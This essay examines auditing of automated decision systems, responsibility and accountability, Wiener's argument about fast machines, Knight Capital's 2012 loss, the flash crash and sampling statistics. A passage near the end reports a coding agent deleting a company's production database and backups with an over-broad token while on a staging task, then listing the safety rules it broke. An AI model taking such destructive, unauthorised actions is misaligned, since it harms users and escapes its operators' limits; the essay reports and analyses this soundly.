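# Automated decisions that people cannot check: auditability, over-reliance and the transfer of responsibility

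## Decision systems, audits and the senses of responsibility

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about cases, such as insurance claims, share trades, visa applications, tax returns or military targets. A person may or may not approve each decision before it takes effect. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both programs that apply a fixed list of rules and those that learned their rules from data. Either kind can decide whether somebody gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview.

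Critics of automated decision systems make three separate complaints. The first is a lack of auditability. Some systems decide so fast, or on so much data, that nobody can check their decisions in time or in full. The second is over-reliance. Everyone relies on machines, in that they act on a machine's output without settling the question independently, and this is mostly harmless. People over-rely on a machine when they accept an output that the evidence available to them should have led them to reject or check. The third is transferred responsibility, which happens when something has gone wrong and people treat the system as the author of the decision, so that no person answers for it. All three complaints predate modern AI, and a system can deserve one without deserving the others.

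### Where a person can stand

People take part in automated decisions as approvers, supervisors or rule-setters. An approver passes or rejects each case. For example, in 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a program that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided between custody and rehabilitation. A supervisor watches a stream of decisions and steps in when something looks wrong, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does. A rule-setter fixes the policy in advance and sees no individual cases. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual adopted a formula that standardised students' grades using their schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

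A person's position in the process limits what they can know. Even with approval, which sounds like the strongest of the three positions, the officer in Durham saw a risk category only after the program had selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the whole arrangement as if it were automatic. A supervisor's inaction counts as consent, so a decision she never looked at takes effect just like one she examined. Rule-setters are even further from individual decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the designers of a decision system determine in advance how it will decide and rarely see what happens to the people it affects.

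In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) tells organisations to define and document their oversight and match it to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where people's rights are in danger. Even good oversight of this kind differs from an audit, because the approver, supervisor and rule-setter are part of the process that produces the decision, while an auditor examines that process from outside.

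### Audits and auditability

An audit is an examination of decisions against a stated standard by someone who can report and act on what they find. This is close to the professional definition from ISO, the international standards body, which describes an audit as a systematic, independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the audited party meets the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry reproduces the full wording.

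Auditability is the degree to which a system's records, design and access allow an audit to be complete, correct and timely. It depends on the organisation as much as on the software, because organisations that expect to be audited keep different records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the components of auditability. It also quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable".

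Much of what people call AI auditing does not meet the definition of an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits of integrated AI systems, looked for an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an assessment of risks at the level of the whole system. More than half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that the work resembled evaluation, which tests how components behave, more than formal auditing.

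### What an audit needs

An audit needs a record, a standard, access, time, coverage, reasons that the auditor can follow, independence and the power to act. A system can fail on one of these even if it does well on the rest.

The record and the standard have to fit each other, which takes care. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose software sends emails on its own. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which nobody can check because it specifies no period, policy or record. Zhao specifies these before anyone looks at the evidence. The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the software sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that a signed-in person had granted beforehand for that recipient and that attachment. This can be checked against three logs, written separately by the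 agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway. For one email of 6 March, the agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in a chat window and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but the permission server's log shows nothing. If the permission server's log is complete, the revised claim is false. No log can show what the person who clicked understood or intended.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) let auditors assess an organisation against laws, published standards or the organisation's own policies. An audit against a policy shows only whether the organisation complies with it, so an organisation can pass even if the policy is unwise or cruel.

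Coverage is harder to establish than a breach. A single authenticated exception refutes the firm's claim about March, but to confirm the claim an auditor would need evidence that the logs had captured every email and that each one conformed. Where a required record is missing, Zhao returns a third verdict, "undecidable". Proof that nobody has tampered with a log does not show that the log is complete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that took readings from 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because the readings might be partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. A digital signature on such a reading would be valid but would authenticate only the first part of the file.

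Audits can be hard to obtain and use even when the law requires their publication. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish "bias audits", with statistics on how applicants of different sexes and racial groups fare. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024, for a total of 116. They report extensive difficulties in identifying and archiving the documents and extracting information from them.

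The auditor needs enough time to do the work, and the result must arrive while somebody can still use it. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit takes place after a system is already in use, repairs may come late and harm may spread in the meantime. Evidence also gets lost over time. In Zhao's example, the permission server's log for the hour relevant to another of the emails disappeared in a storage migration, so no later investigation can recover the answer.

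The auditor must also be able to trace how a case led to its outcome, at least through the steps the standard refers to. A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know the steps that matter. How opaque a system can be and still be auditable depends on the standard, as the example of a lottery will show.

An auditor's independence depends first on who employs the auditor. ISO calls an audit first-party when an organisation audits itself, second-party when customers or other interested outsiders audit it, and third-party when the audit is for certification or required by statute. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations seldom share the results. Ghanem and Al-Bander think that asking only about employment is too narrow. They also ask whether the audited party could have altered the evidence and whether the auditor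 shares components with what is being audited, and they grade the whole audit by the weakest of these answers.

Shared components matter most when one AI system checks another, and the arithmetic is simple. Let the system and its checker each miss a fault with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Both miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of faults. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, and at ρ = 1 it is 10%, so the checker contributes nothing. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. A panel of *n* of them is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent checkers, which at ρ = 0.5 is never more than two for a panel of any size. These results come from a model, and people have to measure case by case how strongly the errors of real systems correlate.

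Finally, someone must be able to act on an audit's findings, though it need not be the auditor. A city department enforces the New York hiring law, and the State Comptroller audited that department's work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and cited problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. An employer's published statistics do little to protect applicants if the enforcing body cannot tell who has complied.

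### Transparency, explanation, monitoring and appeal

People often use "auditable" and "transparent" interchangeably. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing a program's source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for checking it. Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and a person who has read the published rule may still not know whether it was applied to her. Publication may also be harmful, because if a tax authority publishes the signs it uses to detect fraud, fraudsters can learn to avoid them.

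Public disclosure is unnecessary for an audit because cryptography offers another way to check decisions. An agency can publish a commitment, which, like a sealed envelope, hides its contents from outsiders and prevents the agency from changing them later. The agency commits to its decision rule before any cases arrive, and to the inputs and result of each case as it goes. A zero-knowledge proof then lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed result, without revealing any of them. If a court later needs the contents, the agency reveals them to the judge. Such a system is highly auditable even though it is largely secret, whereas a company that publishes all its code but keeps no logs is open but hard to audit.

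An explanation makes a decision understandable to somebody, usually the person it concerns. Even a clear and accurate explanation may not show whether another applicant with the same facts got the same answer, which is the kind of question auditors investigate. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as possible whether or not a system is explainable, but add that explanations make audits more effective.

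The supervisor monitors the system while it runs to catch problems early. Monitoring may involve no outsider and no standard beyond the supervisor's sense that something looks odd. Good monitoring produces logs that an auditor can use later.

A right to appeal belongs to the person affected, covers that person's case and, if the appeal succeeds, leads to a new decision. It does little for people who never suspect an error, and the EDPS observes that people do not always know that a system has made a decision about them. People also do not appeal against mistakes in their own favour. Errors that the people affected do not notice, or that benefit them, will be found only if somebody examines many cases.

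### A lottery, an official and a model that changes every night

An organiser can make a lottery almost completely auditable, even though nothing about the winner explains the win. A computer's random choices can all come from one starting number, called the seed, so the same program with the same seed and the same entrants picks the same winners every time. If the organiser fixes the program and the list of entrants first, and then takes the seed from a source outside its control, such as dice thrown in public, an auditor can rerun the draw and compare the results.

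The United States runs a yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. When Kroll and colleagues examined it in 2016, the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners. Reading or testing the code could not have changed that. The 2012 draw had initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspected the government of favouring particular people, and the State Department could not prove them wrong. Recording the random seed would have fixed most of this. But an organiser could still run the draw repeatedly in private and stop at a result it liked, so the organiser must be committed to the seed from the first run. It could also add invented entrants to the list and give their places to friends.

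Whether an auditor needs to see the reasons for a decision depends on the standard the decision has to meet. A lottery draw is fair if each entrant had the proper chance and nobody controlled the result. An auditor can verify both without knowing why a particular entrant won, because there is no reason to find. An insurer that may refuse claims only on grounds in its policy has to meet a standard that refers to reasons, so its auditor needs to see its reasons for refusing.

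A benefits official who decides conscientiously but keeps no notes can explain any decision when asked, and her superior can question or discipline her. But an auditor has only her memory as evidence of her reasons, and cannot recreate her earlier state of mind to test whether she would decide the same way. If the application forms and outcomes survive, the auditor can at least compare refusal rates between groups of applicants; otherwise there is nothing to examine. Kroll and colleagues remark that the biases of human decision-makers can be difficult to find and root out, whereas an organisation can declare a program's rules before use and verify them afterwards. Having a human decide therefore does not guarantee auditability, and a well-documented program may be easier to audit than the official.

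The third test is a fraud-detection model that its owner retrains every night on the latest data, so its rule changes slightly each day. When a customer complains in May about a refusal in March, the version that produced the refusal may no longer exist. The remedy, which mostly requires storage, is to keep each night's version and write its identifier into the record of every decision. Zhao requires such identifiers in the run record before anyone can confirm that the system in use was the one its owner had documented. With the right version and the original inputs, an auditor can reproduce the March refusal.

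Even perfect archives leave two difficulties. First, approval of one version of a system is evidence only about that version. Many US jurisdictions require certified software for electronic voting, but Kroll and colleagues report that updated, uncertified versions have often gone into use under pressure for fixes and new features. One such change in Ohio led to a lawsuit in 2012. Second, the standard may require like cases to have like outcomes, yet two identical customers who apply on successive days may be judged under different rules. The archive cannot settle whether that counts as a breach, so someone has to decide.

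### Five things that "responsible" can mean

The official without notes could be called to account for decisions that nobody could audit, so finding out what happened is separate from having someone answer for it. Having someone answer for a decision requires some care with the word "responsible", which has more than one sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with the story of a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, and because he got drunk every night, he was responsible for the loss of the ship. The word refers to a duty in the first case and a cause in the second. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to automated systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*.

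An invented case helps distinguish the senses of responsibility. A council's software stops housing support when a tenant's recorded income passes a limit. The council sends the software's supplier a sheet with the limit misprinted, and a technician there enters the misprinted number. A team leader at the council, whose job is to test every such change before it goes live, is in hospital. Her manager knows that nobody is covering for her but lets the change through untested. A tenant who qualified for support stops receiving it, falls behind with the rent and loses her flat.

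The technician, the misprint, the software and the manager's decision are all causally responsible for the tenant losing her flat. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Without the wrong number, the remaining conditions in the set would not have been sufficient for her to lose the flat. Almost any event has many causes under this test, and being one of them does not imply fault.

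Testing changes was the team leader's job, so she had a role duty to do it. She did not test them, but she could not have, so the failure does not count against her.

Blameworthiness requires more than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; the ability to know and consider the likely consequences; and the freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen below the care that people may expect of each other. The technician had no reason to doubt the sheet, but the manager meets all four requirements. If the manager had had good reason to think somebody was covering, perhaps nobody would be to blame for the lost flat. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to warrant blame when nobody meets the conditions for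 it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In common-law countries, a claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers. Under the rule of vicarious liability, the council may have to pay for its manager's negligence because it employs him, even if it did nothing wrong as an organisation and nobody would blame it.

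The council's director had never heard of the sheet or the change. She was not on duty for it, she is not to blame, and she may owe the tenant nothing personally. She is still accountable, in the sense that she has to go before the council's housing committee and explain what happened.

### Actor and forum

Most writers on automated decisions now start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned, which his agents recorded in the Domesday Books. Today the authorities render account to citizens instead. The word can now stand for almost anything good in government, so in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) set out to define it narrowly enough to test.

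Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that posts a report on its website does not meet this definition, because it has informed the public but answered to no forum. A minister who chooses when to speak and takes no questions does not meet it either, because the definition requires both an obligation to explain and a chance for the forum to ask questions. Bovens also holds that transparency is not enough for accountability, because it may give a forum information but does not create one.

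Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, usually expose waste and recommend changes, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An audit can likewise meet the condition that it needs power to act if another body acts on its findings.

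In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an organisation that behaves openly and well. The distinction is useful when a company describes its software as accountable. The company may be praising its own habits, so it should be asked who must answer to whom.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, connect this relationship to the older idea of blame. They argue that people should settle, for any decision system, who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Those whose faulty conduct caused harm are natural candidates for the actor, but an organisation may also designate someone for her position or her ability to explain, as with the council's director. Those who suffered the harm, or their representatives, have a claim to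 a place in the forum. By that reasoning, the housing committee should hear from the tenant as well as the director.

The committee can rely on the director's answers only as far as it can check them. If the council kept the misprinted sheet, the log of the change and the record of the missing test, the committee can compare her account with them. Without these records, it can still dismiss her, but it will not know whether she told the truth.

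### An insurer with 200,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer's system decides 200,000 claims a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, about 1,000 a day. Some of the errors are refusals of valid claims, others are payments the insurer did not owe, and nothing marks them as errors. The insurer has ten reviewers, who each work eight hours a day, and it could use them as approvers, supervisors or internal auditors. Its customers, its regulator and the courts are all possible forums.

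When a system is hard to audit, reviewers have little independent evidence to check its output against, and over-relying on it becomes an easy way to get through their work. If an error then causes harm, each reviewer can truthfully say that they followed the system. Unless an identifiable person has a duty to answer for the decision, that reply can shift responsibility away from them.

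## Decisions made faster than people can check them

The insurer's system settles about 140 claims a minute, far more than ten reviewers can read. A reviewer who finds a wrong refusal the next morning can usually still pay the claim a day late, but other systems can do all their harm before anyone notices it.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this problem in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common assumption that people can always step in and change what a machine does, because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. Wiener conceded that people may sooner or later understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but objected that they may understand it too late.

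Wiener argues that machines act far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, without needing to be more intelligent. People need time to understand how a machine is performing a task, and nothing guarantees that they will understand it before the machine finishes. They may understand it only long after the task is over, so although they can criticise the machine in theory, their criticism may come too late to matter. To prevent a disaster, they have to understand the machine as fast as it acts. He compares this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and stop.

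Wiener concluded only that understanding "may" lag behind, so his argument is not an objection to fast machines in general. It shows that people can lack control of a machine even when they are able to understand it and free to interfere with it. Whether they control it depends on how long they take to understand it and interfere, and on how much the machine does in the meantime.

Wiener argued that an off switch does not help someone who lacks the information that the machine should be stopped. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

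In the bottle factory, unsold bottles pile up faster than the owner learns about them, even though nothing there moves too fast to watch. Wiener therefore described the general problem as one of two controllers working on very different time scales, regardless of which is faster.

### A formula, and Knight Capital

Wiener gave no formula, but a simple one captures the argument:

*L* = *r* × (*d* + *u* + *i*)

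Here *L* is the loss before the machine stops and *r* is the rate of harm. People take time *d* to detect a problem, *u* to understand it well enough to choose a response, and *i* to intervene. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it understates the loss when errors compound. An off switch shortens only *i*. In the bottle factory, *r* is modest and *d* is six months.

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012, when it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

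Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. New code for the router reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

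After the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading after each order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

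Knight could have detected the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the employees generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

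Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as trading opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions had come from, because the account collected them from several sources. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits that applied. Under heavy trading, it also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports.

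The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. This worsened the problem, raising *r* in the formula while the team was trying to shorten *u*. The SEC order does not break the 45 minutes down into detection, understanding and intervention.

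Billions of dollars of unexplained positions were reason enough for the staff to disconnect the router before they understood the fault. A rule requiring this would have removed most of *u* from the formula. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. But disconnecting a broker from the market is a drastic step for a technician to take on a suspicion, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do it.

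The Knight case supports only part of Wiener's argument. Nobody could have checked 1,500 trades a second, and that speed made an ordinary mistake enormously expensive. But the mistake had already been on a server for days, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

### The flash crash and the case for auditing later

An obvious objection to Wiener is that speed prevents checking only while the event is under way. Fast machines can keep logs, which an auditor can study for as long as necessary. The Knight case supports this, because investigators traced the loss to one server and a counter that had been moved seven years earlier. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

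The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 gives the objection less support. US share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down 3.9%. In the next five minutes it fell another 573 points, or about 5.5%, according to testimony by the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010). It then recovered almost as fast. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

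Twelve days later, staff of the SEC and of the futures regulator, the CFTC, published a first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They called reconstructing even a few hours of such trading "an enormous undertaking". In a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), SEC official Gregg Berman said that this report had contained facts but no real explanations. He said the futures data took only a few weeks to collect because a single exchange held all of it. The share data was spread across many exchanges, each with its own formats, and a team needed three months to assemble it. Other teams interviewed traders in up to four sessions a day. Berman thought the work would have ended months earlier if the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders that the SEC had proposed that May, had existed.

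According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final findings came out on 30 September, 147 days after a price collapse that lasted about four and a half minutes. The investigators mostly worked with minute-by-minute totals. People who knew the data had warned them that reconstructing the trading to the millisecond was "just not possible".

Even this long inquiry did not end the argument over the cause. The official explanation in 2010 was that one very large automated sale, of 75,000 futures contracts, hit a nervous market. The selling program had no limit on price or time, so it sold much faster than people might have expected. In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom they accused of placing orders that he never intended to complete. Aldrich and colleagues then analysed complete order records, timed to the millisecond, for one futures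 contract and one fund. They found it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and judged the official explanation consistent with the data. They cautioned, however, that nobody can repeat the events of that afternoon and that analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs that were running. Nobody can therefore rule out that some of those programs were reacting to orders like Sarao's.

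The fault at Knight lay in one firm's code, and investigators could find out what that code did. The flash crash of 6 May arose from many firms' programs reacting to one another, and the records contained the orders but not the rules that had produced them. An auditor could have rerun the US visa lottery from a saved seed, but nobody can rerun that day's market in the same way. The reason for an event can therefore remain in dispute even when the log of what happened is complete.

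### When a later audit is enough

A later audit is an adequate substitute for checking decisions in time only if someone can still undo the errors it finds. The Knight investigation explained the loss but recovered none of the $460 million.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important test of how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Ghanem also proposes a measure of urgency, the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. When the ratio is below one, nobody can properly approve each action, so the organisation must either let the machine act within set bounds or not automate the action.

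Sometimes the only harm from an error is the cost of undoing it. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back the ones it owed, but it lost $460 million on those positions. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40 p.m., including sales of Accenture shares for a cent. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36% at their lowest, well short of that threshold, so the trades in almost 500,000 of its shares during that minute were not cancelled.

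An audit that takes 147 days is good enough for decisions that people can still undo by then. These probably include most of the insurer's wrong payments. They may also include a refusal to pay for a car repair, if the insurer later pays with interest, but may not include a refusal to pay for urgent surgery. An audit cannot undo a missile launch, such as when US Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

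On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The damage turned out to be reversible, but the company could not have counted on that. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging (testing) environment. According to TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026), the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. It used an access token that nobody at PocketOS had realised allowed this. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command had removed the production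 database and its backups in nine seconds.

The formula hardly applies here, because one command did all the harm at once and faster detection would not have saved any data. The command would have run just as fast if a person had typed it. The new element was that no person had chosen to issue it. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The hosting company, Railway, let one command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the live data.

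At first PocketOS had no easy way to recover and began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway's chief executive then helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The deletion was reversible only because another company was able and willing to reverse it. Restoring the data could not undo the customers' outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

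When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. An auditor should not treat this as a log, because the model wrote it after the event in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion.

### Limits set in advance

If nobody can judge each action in time, people can decide beforehand which actions to permit. Wiener gave similar advice, writing that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. Engineers and regulators usually settle for the easier task of limiting the damage if the purpose or the program is wrong.

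Suppose a program halts itself when the loss reaches a cap *C*, and takes a time *m* to do so. Then

*L* ≤ *C* + *r* × *m*

and the three human delays have gone. Since *m* can be a fraction of a second, the cap matters far more than the alertness of the staff.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing enforced it. Knight added an average of about $2.5 million of positions a second that morning, so the account would have hit an enforced limit almost at once. The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have controls of this kind, including caps on the price and size of orders, checks for duplicate orders, and capital thresholds for the whole firm. The case against Knight was based on its failure to comply with that rule.

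Trading halts apply the same idea to a whole market. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main stock index future for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the future trades, testified that the future then stopped falling and recovered, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. CME was judging its own safeguard, and Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the pause caused the recovery. They noticed that late trade reports began to carry a "delayed" label at about the same time, which may have restored traders' confidence in the prices. The SEC soon approved a trial of pauses for individual shares that moved 10% or more within five minutes, and about a dozen shares triggered them in the first few months.

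For software that takes many kinds of action, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope". An accountable person defines in advance what the machine may do at speed, and everything in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A security program might be free to block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and the machine cannot take those that are too urgent to wait for it. At PocketOS, an envelope might have let the agent edit test files but given it no credentials that could delete a storage volume.

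The main task for auditors is therefore to check who set the limits, on what evidence, and whether the limits work when tested. They can also examine a sample of the machine's actions afterwards. The limits change much less often than the machine trades, so people can check them at their own pace.

People can also review a system's controls badly. The SEC's rule required Knight to review its controls regularly, and Knight did. But its initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by generating quotes from test data, and Knight changed that system without checking whether others could make similar errors. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required, without noticing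 that, because of a drafting error, it attested only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

### What the limits leave unchecked

A limit catches only the kind of error it measures. Besides the unconnected position limit, Knight had a working price control, which stopped the router from offering to trade more than 9.5% away from the best market price. The control did not cover the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened. The router was getting the quantity wrong, so even if the control had covered those orders, it would have let through any number of unwanted trades at reasonable prices.

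Limits that are sensible one at a time can also be harmful together. During the flash crash, many firms stopped trading because they had reached their own risk limits or doubted the prices on their screens. Each had good reason to stop, but as they withdrew there were fewer buyers, and prices fell further. An auditor might have approved any one firm's limits, because the danger came from the combination, which no single firm had set. The episode also shows that halting is not always a safe response, because stopping can itself cause harm.

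Finally, limits do not prevent errors that stay within them. If the insurer caps its daily payments and the size of each claim its system may settle alone, the system can still get 1,000 claims wrong every day without reaching either cap. Each mistake is small, and many are reversible, but nobody will reverse them until someone checks the individual claims.

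## Too many decisions and too much data to inspect

If ten reviewers working eight hours a day tried to check all 200,000 of the insurer's daily claims, they would have 1.44 seconds for each claim, which is hardly enough to open the file. At five minutes per claim, they could check 960 a day, or 0.48% of the total. A random sample of that size would include about five of the day's 1,000 errors. To check every claim at that pace, the insurer would need nearly 2,100 reviewers.

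This is a hopeless way to correct errors. But an auditor often wants to know a system's error rate, and can estimate it from a fairly small sample.

### What a random sample can tell the insurer

The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many claims it contains, rather than on their share of the total. If the true error rate is 0.5%, one day's 960 reviews give an estimate with a margin of about 0.45 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use. After 20 days, the reviewers have read 19,200 claims and the margin is down to 0.1 points. The margin would be the same if the system decided two million claims a day.

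Showing that errors are very rare takes longer. If the error rate is *p* and reviewers read *n* random claims, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the reviewers find no errors in *n* random claims, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence, the reviewers have to read 30,000 claims without finding an error, which takes them about a month.

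A good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, the chance of 30,000 clean reviews is only 22%. If the reviewers find one error, they would need to check about 47,000 claims in total, without finding a second, to reach the same conclusion. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every error. If they miss half, 30,000 clean reviews rule out only a rate above 2 in 10,000.

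Reviewing a sample can still help the 995 or so customers whose errors it missed if those errors have the same cause as the ones it found. Suppose the reviewers notice that the system refused several claims because it had confused the day with the month. The insurer can then search all its claims for ambiguous dates and correct the other decisions with the same error.

### Errors concentrated in one group

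An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a few people. Suppose 1% of claims come with documents in a foreign language, and the system gets 2% of these wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.515%, which reviewers could not distinguish from 0.5% with any practical sample.

To detect the difference, the reviewers have to compare the two groups. The usual formula for the number of cases they need from each is

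*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 2% and 0.5%, *n* is roughly 860. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough here because 860 ordinary claims would contain only about four errors.

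A daily random sample of 960 claims includes about ten with foreign documents, so collecting 860 such claims takes about 90 days. Somewhat fewer would be enough because the sample would contain so many ordinary claims, but collecting them would still take weeks. If the reviewers instead deliberately select 860 claims from each group, they finish in two days. The system wrongly decides 40 claims with foreign documents every day, so it would make about 80 such errors before anyone notices if reviewers select the claims deliberately, compared with 3,600 if they wait 90 days for a random sample.

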